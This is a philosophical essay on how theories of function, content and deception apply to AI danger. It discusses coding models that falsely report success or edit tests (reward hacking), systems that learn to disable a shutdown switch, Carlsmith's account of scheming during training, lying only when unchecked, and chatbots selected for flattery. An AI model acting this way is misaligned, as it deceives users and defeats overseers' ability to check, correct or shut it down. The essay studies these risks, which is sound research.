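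Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, also reject Skyrms's definition of misinformation. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and you lift the third cup and find nothing. Your probabilities change from (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). The other empty cup now seems more likely to hold the ball than before, but you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis therefore hold that a signal misleads only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall.

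This standard is sensible but has an awkward result. Once the fireflies' mimicry has settled into a stable pattern, a male who sees a flash learns that a female of one genus or the other is nearby, but the flash does not change how likely one genus is relative to the other. He is better informed, so Fallis and Lewis concluded that the flash did not deceive him. Their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, gives a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead and deceive.

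### A fair deal with misleading signals

In *Deception as cooperation*, Martínez criticises theories that define deception as benefiting from a misleading signal. He calls these theories "functional", but he means Skyrms's and does not discuss Artiga and Paternotte's. He uses a game of Skyrms's, which Fallis and Lewis illustrate with an imaginary species. The species has three equally common types of female. A female signals to a male, who then chooses where they will mate. In each cell below, the female's payoff comes first.

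| Female | On land | In water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Martínez considers an arrangement halfway between what is best for the females and what is best for the males. Terrestrial females send a "beach" signal 70 per cent of the time, and amphibious females 30 per cent. When an amphibious female sends it, the male's probability that she is amphibious falls from 0.33 to 0.3. He goes to the beach, so she gets a payoff of 10 instead of 2, and he gets 8 instead of 10. She has deceived him by Skyrms's definition.

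Yet the arrangement as a whole is fair. Females average 7.33, midway between 4.67 and 10, and males average 9.33, midway between 8.67 and 10. Martínez finds it odd to call this manipulation. He thinks we should judge the whole system of signals, since a single signal is only a means of making the system work.

Artiga and Paternotte can accept that the arrangement is fair, because they allow deception that benefits everyone. But if the signal persists because the arrangement suits both sides, Martínez's point about whole systems raises doubt about whether its function is to mislead. That doubt doesn't apply to the false reports of success, because raters who want working programs gain nothing from being misled.

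### Deception as mimicry

Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, answer Birch by revising their earlier definition of deception. The victim's state must now have false *content*, and the deceiver must cause that state by being a partial copy of something else. The orchid is a partial copy of a female bee, and it puts a male bee into the state a female would cause. The content of that state is false when the cause is a flower.

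A deceptive signal can be a copy of something that doesn't exist. One caterpillar looks like a snake but not like any particular species, and a liar's new sentence copies what an honest speaker would have said. Similarly, the coding model's report is a partial copy of the report an honest programmer would write after succeeding.

Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike, and both taste bad. A bird that sees one cannot tell which it is, but it is not mistaken about anything, so the resemblance is not deceptive. For the same reason, the alarm call for snakes and hawks is not deceptive if it means "snake or hawk". Under the revised definition, hiding the truth is no longer enough to count as deception. A report that left out a failed test would be deceptive only if its function were to create or preserve a false belief, for instance that all the tests had passed.

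The revision makes what counts as deception depend on a theory of content. On Millikan's theory, the bee's state represents a female bee, but on Neander's it may represent only something with a certain look and smell, which the flower has. It seems wrong for such a clear case of deception to depend on that dispute, and Birch's definition avoids the problem.

The problem hardly matters for AI systems that deceive people, because the false content has to be in the victim's mind, and nobody doubts that a user can have a false belief. Even Searle could agree that the second coding model deceives people in this sense, if he accepted that training can give its reports a function.

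### Definitions made for AI

The computer scientists Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, keep belief and intention but define both by behaviour. They use a diagram that shows what each agent observes and decides and how the outcomes depend on those decisions. An agent believes something if it acts as though it knew it to be true, and would have acted differently had it known it to be false. It intends an effect if the effect is its reason for acting, so that it would have acted differently had the effect already been secured. S then deceives T about a claim if:

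1. S intends to bring about T's decision.
2. T believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. S does not believe the claim.

In their war game, an army is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and it can defend or retreat. Its opponent wants to attack only a weak army, so it attacks only if the army retreats. The army gets 2 points for escaping attack and 1 for doing what suits its strength, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak army therefore gets 1 if it retreats and 2 if it defends, so it defends and the opponent takes it for strong. All three conditions for deception hold. A tennis umpire who misjudges a ball, by contrast, does not deceive the player, because the umpire believes the call.

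Ward and colleagues call their definitions functional, but they mean that the definitions depend on a model's behaviour, not its history. A researcher could apply their test of intention to the coding model by having the rater approve whatever the model writes, and telling the model so. If the model keeps claiming success out of habit, it does not intend to gain approval, and so does not deceive by their definition. It still deceives on Artiga and Paternotte's account, because of how it acquired the habit.

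Thormann (2026), in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, argues that behaviour is not enough to identify the more sophisticated kind of deception. Suppose a language model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, although there is none. When a user doubts this, the model convinces her by linking to a forum. The model has only passed on its own mistake, but its statement is deceptive by Tarsney's behavioural definition, because it moves her away from what she would believe if she had all the relevant information. Dung's definition of a minimal capacity for deception requires that the false belief serve the system's goals, and convincing users may well serve a goal of pleasing them.

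This example does not count against the functional account. If linking to sources persisted because the sources usually supported true answers, its function is not to mislead people.

Thormann's solution is to require internal states that work like beliefs and desires but may be much simpler. The two kinds of state must together have the function of producing behaviour that brings about the desired outcome if the belief is true, and different combinations must lead to different behaviour. A thermostat with an adjustable target just qualifies. An animal's alarm call that always triggers the same flight does not. A system *strategically deceives* someone if:

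1. It causes them to have a false belief.
2. It has a belief-like state that represents the truth.
3. It acts from a desire-like state for them to have the false belief, together with a belief-like state that its behaviour will bring this about.

The functions in this definition are etiological too, so Thormann adds to Artiga and Paternotte's approach more than he replaces it. A chatbot that flatters users only because contradicting them lowered its ratings is not a strategic deceiver. Thormann compares such conditioned deception to an opossum playing dead. The second coding model's deception is also conditioned.

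Some evidence suggests that language models have states of the required kinds. Yang and colleagues told models either to answer honestly or to lie. When they replaced certain activations from the lying runs with activations from the honest ones, the models answered honestly. Zhu and colleagues used probes to decode, from a model's activations, both what a character in a story believed and what was true. But Thormann thinks it is still unclear whether models represent how their answers will affect a reader's beliefs, and choose answers for those effects. He suggests looking for such a representation at the end of a deceptive answer, then altering it to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving.

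### Deception that takes comprehension

A deceptive act can be new without requiring much understanding. The cuttlefish's pattern on the aquarium tiles was one example. A model with a trained habit of claiming success can also claim success on a program that nobody has written before.

Keeping track of other agents' beliefs does not require comprehension either. Thormann imagines an AI system trained on a game that rewards bluffing. It has states that track what a move will make its opponent believe, and it uses them to choose its moves. It would count as a strategic deceiver, but it could deceive only about that game.

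A deceiver needs comprehension when it has to work out a new deception for a particular person in unfamiliar circumstances. Suppose an auditor has the coding model's logs and will run the program tomorrow. She will then discover that the model's usual claim of success is false. To deceive her, the model would have to work out what the logs show and what she will infer from them, find an innocent explanation for the failure, and keep its later answers consistent with it. It would have to combine facts about the program, the logs and the auditor, much as a person combines "the fly is in the jar" with "the jar is shut". Scheming, in which a system hides its aims until it can safely pursue them, would probably often require such deception. The auditor would soon catch a model that had only the trained habit of claiming success, but that model could go on deceiving every user who, like the raters,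 never ran the program.

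## Does danger depend on a system's history or on what it is now disposed to do?

Imagine two coding models with identical weights that write the same false reports of success, although only one acquired the habit by misleading its raters. On the functional account of deception, that model deceives its users and the other only makes mistakes. But both send the same reports to the same people, and the same faulty programs go into use, so someone deciding whether to trust these models may wonder why their history should matter. Philosophers first met this problem in a thought experiment about a person.

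### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. His body breaks up into its elements and, by coincidence, the tree turns into an exact physical replica of him. This "Swampman" moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophical articles, and nobody can tell the difference (passage quoted in Millikan 1996, *On Swampkinds*). But Davidson thought that Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends, because he had never met them, and that he meant nothing by the sounds he made.

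Davidson's theory of meaning relied on a person's past dealings with the world. Teleosemantics, which relies on selection and learning, also implies that Swampman's brain states have no content, because his parts have no functions. Many people find this incredible, since if you ask Swampman the way to the station, he will give you directions that get you there.

Consciousness makes the Swampman case harder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers think consciousness depends only on the body's present physical state. If so, Swampman can have a sensation of red, and it presumably seems to him that something is red, which sounds like a state with content. Dretske denied that consciousness depends only on the body's present state, while Neander and Papineau deny that a conscious being must have states with content.

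Neander also gave a reason to distrust our reaction to Swampman. In nature, nothing as intricately organised as an eye exists without a history of selection, so people are usually right to infer a function from that kind of organisation. They make the same inference about Swampman, but it fails because he has no such history. In a later paper, Neander pointed out that biologists' definition of a species excludes Swampman from humanity. Millikan agrees, but asks why this is more than a fact about how biologists use a word.

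Millikan answers that sciences study *real kinds*, groups whose members are alike for a reason, so that examining a few tells us about most of the others. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one, because frogs' genes are copies of earlier frogs' genes and selection removes harmful mutations. You and Davidson belong to a real kind of this sort, while Davidson and Swampman belong to another because they have the same inner structure. But nothing explains why you and Swampman are alike, so no science of human thought covers both of you, and Millikan concludes that Swampman has no beliefs.

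Papineau takes the milder view that teleosemantics is a theory of what beliefs are in the actual world, so a merely possible creature that had beliefs without a history would not count against it. Critics reply that this gives up the aim of explaining what content is.

Millikan's answer is a reasonable defence of her theory of content, but it doesn't show that Swampman would be safe. She grants that we can reliably infer Swampman's properties from Davidson's, because their inner structure is the same. If Davidson drove too fast, we should expect Swampman to do the same.

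### Three networks that behave like a trained agent

Such cases are less far-fetched for machines. Suppose engineers have used reinforcement learning to train a network until it mastered the game with the coin and the chest, and have now switched learning off. There are at least three other ways to get a network that plays like this one.

A duplicate of a trained network could arise by chance if a program filled a network with random numbers and happened to hit on the same weights, as in Coelho Mollo and Millière's example of Swamp LLM. For a network with a million weights, each of which can take 65,536 values, the odds against this are about 1 followed by 4.8 million zeros, but it is physically possible. On an etiological theory, the duplicate's weights have no functions. Butlin accepts that a newly formed Swampman, a chance duplicate of a person, would not be an agent, so he should say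 the same of the duplicate network. According to Landau and Keren, Shea thinks a Swampman would begin to acquire content once he interacted with his surroundings and learned from feedback. A network that no longer learns would presumably never acquire content in this way.

The second way is imitation. Engineers record what the trained network does in each situation and use supervised learning to train a second network to do the same. In the hall, for instance, the correct answer is "door". This *mimic* has never received a reward for opening a chest. Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its learning was not sensitive to instrumental value. The first network goes through the door because the door is useful, but that usefulness affects the mimic only through the examples it learned from.

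That verdict is harder to accept than the one about the chance duplicate, because imitation is a common way of passing on useful behaviour. If the engineers chose the first network to imitate because it kept reaching the chest, the mimic's moves are copies that exist because the original moves succeeded. Going through the door would then have the function of reaching the chest by Millikan's first clause, even in the mimic.

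Unlike the chance duplicate, a mimic may also behave differently from the system it imitates. Training made the two agree in the situations that the examples covered. If the game later puts them both in a cellar, which the examples did not include, they may act differently.

The third way is to copy the weights from one computer to another. Unlike the chance duplicate, the copy has a history. Millikan's definition includes "a copy of a copy", and engineers copy a network because it works, so the copied weights inherit the functions of the originals. If a copying fault changes some of the weights and the new network walks into walls, it is malfunctioning, as a diseased heart is. A chance network with the same weights would also walk into walls, but on Millikan's view it would not be malfunctioning, because it would have no functions.

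Butlin counts a network as an agent even after learning stops, because of the process that shaped it. The same process shaped any copy of the network, so his reasoning seems to apply to a copy that has never itself been trained, although he says that his claims about agency concern particular implementations of an algorithm, not the algorithm itself. Companies usually train a model once and then run many copies of it, so a theory on which copies have no goals would imply that nearly every AI system people use has none.

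| Network | Acts like the trained agent | Functions, if history fixes them | Content, if history fixes it | Goal, on Butlin's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance duplicate | Yes | No | No | No |
| Mimic | Where the examples covered the situation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Presumably |

### The argument from duplicates

The chance duplicate gives the clearest argument against making danger depend on history:

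1. Two systems with the same weights, program and learning rule respond in the same way to the same inputs. (If they choose partly at random, they have the same probabilities.)
2. How dangerous a system is in a certain setting depends on how it would respond there and what its responses would bring about.
3. So a trained agent and its chance duplicate are equally dangerous in the same setting.
4. If history fixes functions, goals and content, the trained agent has them and the duplicate does not.
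5. So a system without any of these can be just as dangerous as a system that has them.
6. So functions, goals and content, defined by history, are not necessary for danger.

Millikan's reply about real kinds does not help against this argument, because she was resisting the claim that Swampman has beliefs, and step 4 relies on her view that he has none. Someone could reject step 4 by agreeing with Papineau that a being without a history might still have states with content, or by defining function without reference to history. The philosopher Bence Nanay, for example, holds roughly that a trait's function is whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. But then the duplicate has content or functions without a history, and history is still not necessary for danger.

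Searle might object to step 2 that if the duplicate has no real goal, any harm it does is an accident, like a rockslide. But even if people call the harm an accident, they would need the same precautions against the duplicate as against the trained agent, including measures to stop it from getting around the other precautions.

Deployment functions would not show that danger depends on history either. They come from what people use a system for, so the duplicate could acquire one on its first day of use. But it would be just as dangerous without one, for example if somebody had switched it on by mistake.

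The duplicate does have a goal in another sense, which researchers can test for without knowing where it came from. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe such a test. They observe a path τ that a system takes and ask how probable that path would be if the system were pursuing some goal. Since they do not know which goal, they average over the candidates:

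p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R),

where R is a possible goal and η(R) is how likely that goal seemed beforehand. They then compare the result with the probability of the same path if it came from a "device", which follows some rule without pursuing anything.

One test uses a system's behaviour to estimate the probability that it is an agent, and it has been applied to paths through a small grid of squares. One system reliably went to the square where its target used to be. Although this was the wrong place, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the system was an agent. Another system had memorised one route and got stuck when it started from a different square, and its probability was only about 0.07. The test is practical only in very simple worlds, because the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. But a chance duplicate of the first system would take the same paths and get the same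 result. So the argument from duplicates shows that danger does not require a history, but not that a system could be dangerous in this way without being organised to pursue something.

### What history is good for

No one has ever found a chance duplicate. Millikan compares a thing's present abilities to the red of litmus paper, which is a sign of acid but isn't what makes something acidic. In the actual world, she says, everything organised enough to look purposeful has the kind of history that gives it purposes. Someone worried about danger can reverse the comparison, because they mainly want to know what a system is disposed to do, and its history may be a sign of that.

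Suppose a table lists one of four moves for each of a million game screens, and only one move per screen is good. If somebody filled in the table at random and the first 1,000 entries all turn out to be good, the next entry still has only a one in four chance of being good. If a training procedure filled it in, 1,000 good entries are a strong sign that the next will be good too, because whatever produced them probably worked on the rest as well. The table's history explains why there is any order in it, and so gives us a reason to expect more order in the entries we haven't checked.

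Engineers need such reasons because they cannot observe a disposition in every situation where it might matter. Millikan raises a similar difficulty for philosophers who want Swampman's dispositions to settle whom he is thinking about. Swampman is disposed to recognise Davidson's wife, but not if she is in disguise, if he has lost his glasses, or if her double turns up, and nobody has said which of these situations count. Similarly, what a coding model is disposed to do depends on the request, its tools and the output of the last test. Nobody can try every combination, so any forecast has to rely partly on something other than tests.

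A thing's function alone is a poor guide to what it will do, however, because things often fail to perform their functions. In *Explanation in Biopsychology* (1993), Millikan points out that predators typically fail many times for every catch. She also mentions a rumour that human babies go into instant hibernation in very cold water. If this ability has saved enough babies to spread the genes for it, saving them is its function, although hardly any baby ever needs it. Behaviour is especially unreliable because it succeeds only in suitable surroundings, and an animal has much less control over its surroundings than over its own blood.

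Developers have an advantage over biologists because they can record how often a system succeeded in training and under what conditions. That record should be a good guide to its later performance as long as the conditions stay the same.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues tested what happens when the conditions change. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earned 10 points and ended the game, and nothing else earned points. A program generated the levels, so a system could not do well by memorising one route. But in training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

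The researchers then put the coin in random places. The trained system still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this *goal misgeneralisation*, which happens when a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but seems to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. They think it could be more dangerous than a loss of ability, because a system that has stopped working properly can cause only accidents, whereas one that still works well can use its abilities to bring about a very bad outcome.

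The system often collected the coin anyway, because the coin was in its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up with 100,000 training levels, the trained system got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline system got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the trained system had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues changed the training history slightly, by putting the coin in a random place in 2 per cent of the training levels, and the system became much better at getting the coin wherever it was. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the right-hand fifth of each training level. That was enough for the system to go for coins anywhere in the level, including parts where it had never seen one.

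Langosco and colleagues also examined what the two parts of their original system had learned. The *actor* chose the moves, while the *critic* estimated how much reward was still to come, and training adjusted the actor to suit those estimates. The critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. This suggested that the system might have learned to reach the wall, so the researchers tested it with a permeable wall. An actor aiming for the wall should have stopped there, but this one ran straight through all 114 times it reached one. A single training history had therefore given the critic a preference for the wall and the actor a tendency to keep going right, without directing either toward the coin.

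### Which did training select, "reach the coin" or "go right"?

Buller says that selection in polar bears was *for* warm coats and only *of* heavy ones. Going right helped the system in training, so it was not a by-product like the coat's weight. It brought the system to the wall, where the coin was, and the coin brought the reward. Training strengthened the whole chain, as selection did with the frog's signal, so we cannot single out one link from the causes of past success alone.

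Etiological theories can be used to pick out a link, but they differ on which one. A follower of Millikan would probably say that the running is for reaching the coin, because it earned a reward only when there was a coin at the end. On this view, the running fails to perform its function when somebody moves the coin. A follower of Neander would ask what training had made the system respond to, which seems to be the layout of the level, since the coin itself had little or no influence. On Butlin's view, the goal of the whole system is apparently greater reward, because that is what its learning process promoted.

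These descriptions all fit the same training record, but they are not equally useful for prediction. Someone who knew only that the running was for reaching coins, or for gaining reward, would wrongly expect the system to turn back for a coin it had missed, even though both descriptions may be correct. The description "go right" predicts what the system does, but the researchers had to move the coin and open the wall before they could be confident of it.

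Other games had similar results. In one, the system earned points only by opening chests, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so looking for keys was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the system went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it even spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Training had rewarded collecting keys as a means of opening chests, and the system kept collecting them when it had no chests left to use them on. Russell's worry was that machines would gather resources that help them, but this system also gathered resources that didn't.

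In another game, the researchers trained a system to go to a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Training had rewarded going to yellow things and going to lines equally, so something else must have determined the choice, probably which feature was easier for the network to learn. Predicting what a system will do therefore requires knowing how networks learn as well as what training rewarded.

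But an engineer can at least learn from the training record which questions it leaves open. Anyone who knew that the coin had always been at the far right could have worked out before any test that the rewards did not distinguish coins from ends of levels. An engineer who had only a chance duplicate of the system, and knew nothing about the original, would not know what to test first.

These were fairly small networks, each trained on a single game. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text before it receives any rewards, so it may generalise differently, but its training can contain the same ambiguity. Suppose that in training, every program a coding model wrote either worked and passed its tests, or did neither. The rewards would be the same whether the model was learning to make programs work or to make tests pass. If a user later supplied a faulty test, a program could do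 one without the other, just as moving the coin made it possible to reach the wall without reaching the coin.

Now suppose that in some training tasks the model could edit the tests, and earned its reward by doing so. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring highly in a way the designers did not intend. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system scores badly by the original reward. History is a better guide to reward hacking, because the training record includes cases in which a program that did not work passed the tests and the model was rewarded. An engineer who found those cases should expect the model to edit more tests.

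She would be much less sure what the model would do with a company's accounts if another program were going to check them. Training may have strengthened a habit of editing tests, or a more general habit of satisfying whatever checks its work. If every checker in training was a test, both habits would have earned the same rewards. To find out which habit the model has, she could give it some accounts that do not balance and see whether it reports the error or hides it.

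## Which accounts of AI danger need understanding?

A coding model that has learned to satisfy whatever checks its work might hide a loss in a company's accounts. People who fear AI usually have larger harms in mind. A *threat model* is a step-by-step account of how an AI system could cause serious harm. Four threat models are common, and they differ widely in how much the system would have to understand.

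### A badly specified objective

King Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and he got what he asked for. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, compare a carelessly chosen objective to a wish of this kind. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. People train a system to raise some measure that stands in for what they want.
2. The system becomes good at raising it.
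3. Some ways of raising the measure badly damage what people want.
4. Nobody stops the system in time.

In one example, designers wanted a system to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points. The system steered in circles, collecting points again and again, instead of winning races.

The system needed no idea of racing to find a loophole in the rules, although premise 2 might seem to require such understanding. Circling earned more points than racing did, so training strengthened circling.

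This threat doesn't even require a goal. Suppose a website shows each visitor, who comes only once, either a calm video that 5 per cent of people click on or an angry one that 8 per cent click on. The system that chooses the video gets a reward of 1 for every click. Like the system with the lamp, it can't use one choice to prepare for another, so by Butlin's test it has no goal. Training will still push it towards the angry video until nearly everybody sees it. With a million visitors a day, the site then gets about 80,000 clicks instead of 50,000, and any effect of the anger on visitors is a by-product. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) gives the real case of YouTube, whose recommendations promoted controversy and misinformation in the pursuit of engagement.

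The danger is greater when the system has a goal. If the same visitors come back every day and the reward covers the whole series of visits, the system may learn to show a video that few people click on but that makes visitors easier to provoke the next day.

The stories that frighten people most involve much more capable systems. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells a version of Bostrom's paperclip story in which a machine has to make exactly one million paperclips. After making them, it can never be certain of its count, so it turns the solar system into equipment for counting them again. Trial and error on a website could not teach a system to do that, because the system would have to plan in conditions it had never encountered, which takes comprehension.

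### Power as a means to almost anything

A machine that only wants to prove theorems could still use money, because money would pay for research assistants and computers. The *instrumental convergence thesis* is the general claim that certain subgoals, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown, help with a wide variety of final goals. The second threat model builds on it:

1. An AI system has some goal.
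2. Resources and continued operation would help it to achieve that goal.
3. So it tends to seek them.
4. It succeeds on a large scale.
5. People need the same resources, or get in its way, and it disempowers them.

A system can learn step 3 from averages, although the step seems to require understanding that power would help. Suppose the system earns one point a minute at some task, and after each minute there is a 1 in 10 chance that somebody switches it off. It will earn 10 points on average. Now suppose it can interfere with the switch, which loses it 2 points but cuts the chance to 1 in 100. Its average becomes 100 − 2 = 98. If a Monte Carlo system happens to interfere in a few early runs, it will record higher totals in those runs and come to do it every time, without any representation of what the switch is for. The sums are the same whether the points are for coins or for theorems.

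Seeking power therefore requires only a goal, provided that the system has had practice. A system can't practise taking over a country, though. To seek a kind of power it never had in training, it needs states that represent what would lead to what, so it needs content. To win against people who resist, it would need more. Bales and colleagues mention sophisticated misinformation campaigns, new military technologies and profits on the stock market. They say their argument doesn't assume consciousness or humanlike beliefs and desires, only great ability at tasks that are useful for gaining power. That is fair, but a system that could do all these things and combine them in one plan would surely have a flexible grasp of what its representations are about.

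They also describe two easier ways to gain power. Software is easy to copy, so AI systems might prevail by cooperating in very large numbers. People might also hand power over, for instance by letting AI control military drones, in which case the AI wouldn't have to work out how to get control of them.

Most critics of this threat model dispute the claim about subgoals and don't address understanding. According to Bales and colleagues, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow found that some of the proposed subgoals are plausibly useful for most goals and others are not. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, points out that the goals that matter are those future systems will actually have, which may not be typical of goals in general. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI system would have reason not to improve itself, because it couldn't be sure that its improved successor would share its goals.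 Salib's argument is reassuring only about systems that can foresee this problem, since a system that understood too little to foresee it would lack this reason not to improve itself.

### Scheming

An AI system *schemes* if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, gives three conditions for this:

1. *Situational awareness.* The model understands that it is a model in training, what the training rewards, and roughly what the world is like.
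2. *Beyond-episode goals.* An episode is the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. The model cares about what happens after it ends.
3. *A strategy.* The model believes that earning reward now will give it, or other AI systems, more power to achieve those goals later.

Carlsmith guessed that a model would have about a 25 per cent chance of scheming if it were goal-directed, situationally aware and somewhat more capable than people, and if its developers trained it by the usual methods on a variety of long tasks.

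In this threat model, understanding is part of the first condition. Something simpler was enough in the case of the switch, because the system learned to interfere with it from earlier runs in which doing so was rewarded. But a schemer's reward comes only after training, so no earlier run has included it and it can't have raised any average. The system has to *anticipate* the reward, and for that it needs states that represent its training, the people who oversee that training, and what those people will do with a model that performs well.

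A small calculation gives an idea of how much this involves. Let c be what the system gives up by playing along, p the chance that its goal survives the rest of training, q the chance that it then gains power, and V what that power would be worth to it. Scheming pays only if

p × q × V > c.

If p is 0.3 and q is 0.1, V has to be more than 33 times c. The system needn't write any of this down, but if it schemes because scheming is to its advantage, it must be sensitive to all four quantities, and it has no past cases to learn them from. Carlsmith himself has doubts about p, because training keeps adjusting a model after it has begun scheming and may well change its goals.

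The system must also apply what it knows to itself. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) distinguishes knowing how people evaluate language models from being able to use that knowledge when one is the model being evaluated. A language model's training data will include the fact that developers retrain models that misbehave. To act on this, the model must treat "the model that they are testing" and itself as the same thing. Recognising when two thoughts are about the same thing is one of the abilities that Millikan used to distinguish human thought from simple signals. Carlsmith's condition of "situational awareness" concerns only what a model knows and can use, not whether it is conscious. He expects advanced systems that work on the open internet to acquire this awareness unless somebody prevents it, because it is useful there and the facts are easy to find.

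### Could selection alone produce the same conduct?

Barnyard grass is a weed that grows among rice. For many generations, farmers have pulled up the plants they could tell apart from rice. Some barnyard grass now looks so much like rice that farmers miss it, even though the weed has no representation of farmers.

Training might do the same to a model. Suppose that a coding model falsely claims success after 20 per cent of its failures. Its developers check only the tasks that come with a log file, and they penalise every false claim they find. If the model can detect the log file, training may drive the false claims in those tasks almost to zero and leave the rate in the others at about 20 per cent, though the penalties may also make the model more honest everywhere. In the first case, the model makes false claims almost only when nobody is going to check, as a schemer might, but this is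 because training has removed the false claims only where the developers looked for them. The only content involved is a state that tracks the log file.

If the developers announced that they would check every task from now on, a schemer would start telling the truth in the tasks without a log file. The other model would carry on as before, and they would soon catch it. It also isn't waiting for an opportunity, so it wouldn't use a chance to copy itself to another computer. Carlsmith considers schemers the most frightening kind of misaligned AI because they would try hardest to prevent people from finding out, and might sabotage efforts to control later systems. Weeding can produce a model that escapes notice, but not one that sabotages such efforts.

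Selection might also produce a real schemer. Carlsmith describes two ways. Training may happen to give a model a long-term goal, which the model starts to protect once it knows its situation. Or gradient descent may give the model such a goal because that is the easiest way to improve its performance, since a schemer tries hard to do well. He thinks the second way faces a serious objection, because gradient descent works by tiny changes and each would have to raise the reward. He also lists pressures against scheming. A schemer puts effort into long-term plans that could have gone into the task, and until a model knows that it is in training, a long-term goal will sometimes reduce its reward. In either case, selection explains how the schemer arose, but the schemer still has to represent its overseers to scheme.

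### Selection among competing systems

Selection can continue after the developers have finished training. The fourth threat model concerns the market, or an arms race, rather than any one machine:

1. AI systems differ, and companies, armies and customers keep, copy and imitate the ones that serve them best.
2. Some of the traits that help a system to spread are harmful to people.
3. Nobody removes these traits as fast as they spread.
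4. So harmful traits become common.

Suppose that two chatbots share a market. One is candid and keeps 80 per cent of its customers each month. The other flatters people and keeps 90 per cent. New customers replace those who leave, and they choose between the chatbots in proportion to the customers that each has kept. The ratio of flattered to unflattered customers then grows every month by a factor of

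0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125.

If the flatterer starts with 10 per cent of the market, it will have more than 90 per cent after 38 months.

This can happen without either chatbot having a goal or representing its rival. The flattery has a function, as the coronavirus's spike does, because it keeps the chatbot that flatters in use. Millikan's first clause fits this case better than it fits training, because companies actually copy a system that sells. Only the customers understand anything in this case, and they may not realise that they are selecting for flattery.

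Someone could reply that people cause this danger, and Searle could accept the whole account on those terms. Premise 3 is more doubtful, because a company can change every copy of its chatbot overnight, which no farmer can do with a weed, and governments can ban a harmful trait. But a company that removes a popular trait may lose customers to a competitor that keeps it.

Bales and colleagues use competition differently, to explain why companies and governments might release AI systems without making them safe. AI Frontiers discusses competition between AI systems and humanity for scarce resources, where each side acts on what it expects the other to do. Such a system would have to represent people's plans, so this threat is closer to power-seeking than to the chatbots.

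| Threat model | Where understanding seems to enter | Least that the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Badly specified objective | Finding a loophole in the measure | A function (comprehension, for the solar-system version) |
| Power-seeking | Seeing that power would help | A goal, if it has had practice; content, for new kinds of power; comprehension, to defeat people who resist |
| Scheming | Knowing that it is in training and what its overseers reward | Content about itself, its training and its overseers, with enough comprehension to combine them |
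| Selection among systems | Nowhere in the systems | A function |

### Could a machine without understanding do enough?

Some people accept all this and still think that a machine without comprehension would be too limited to do great harm by itself. This is the capability route to safety, which Brooks came close to taking. We can test it by giving machines tasks. If a machine succeeds at a dangerous task, its lack of comprehension does not make it any safer.

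METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve to an AI system's results on the same tasks, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where t is the time that a person needs and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the system's *50 per cent time horizon*. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the system has an 80 per cent chance with a two-hour task and a 20 per cent chance with a 32-hour one. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are. It does not measure how long the system can work alone, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people.

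In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. After METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year.

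The results are much weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, they designed new tests of AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the model solved some that no earlier public model had solved. But it sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on.

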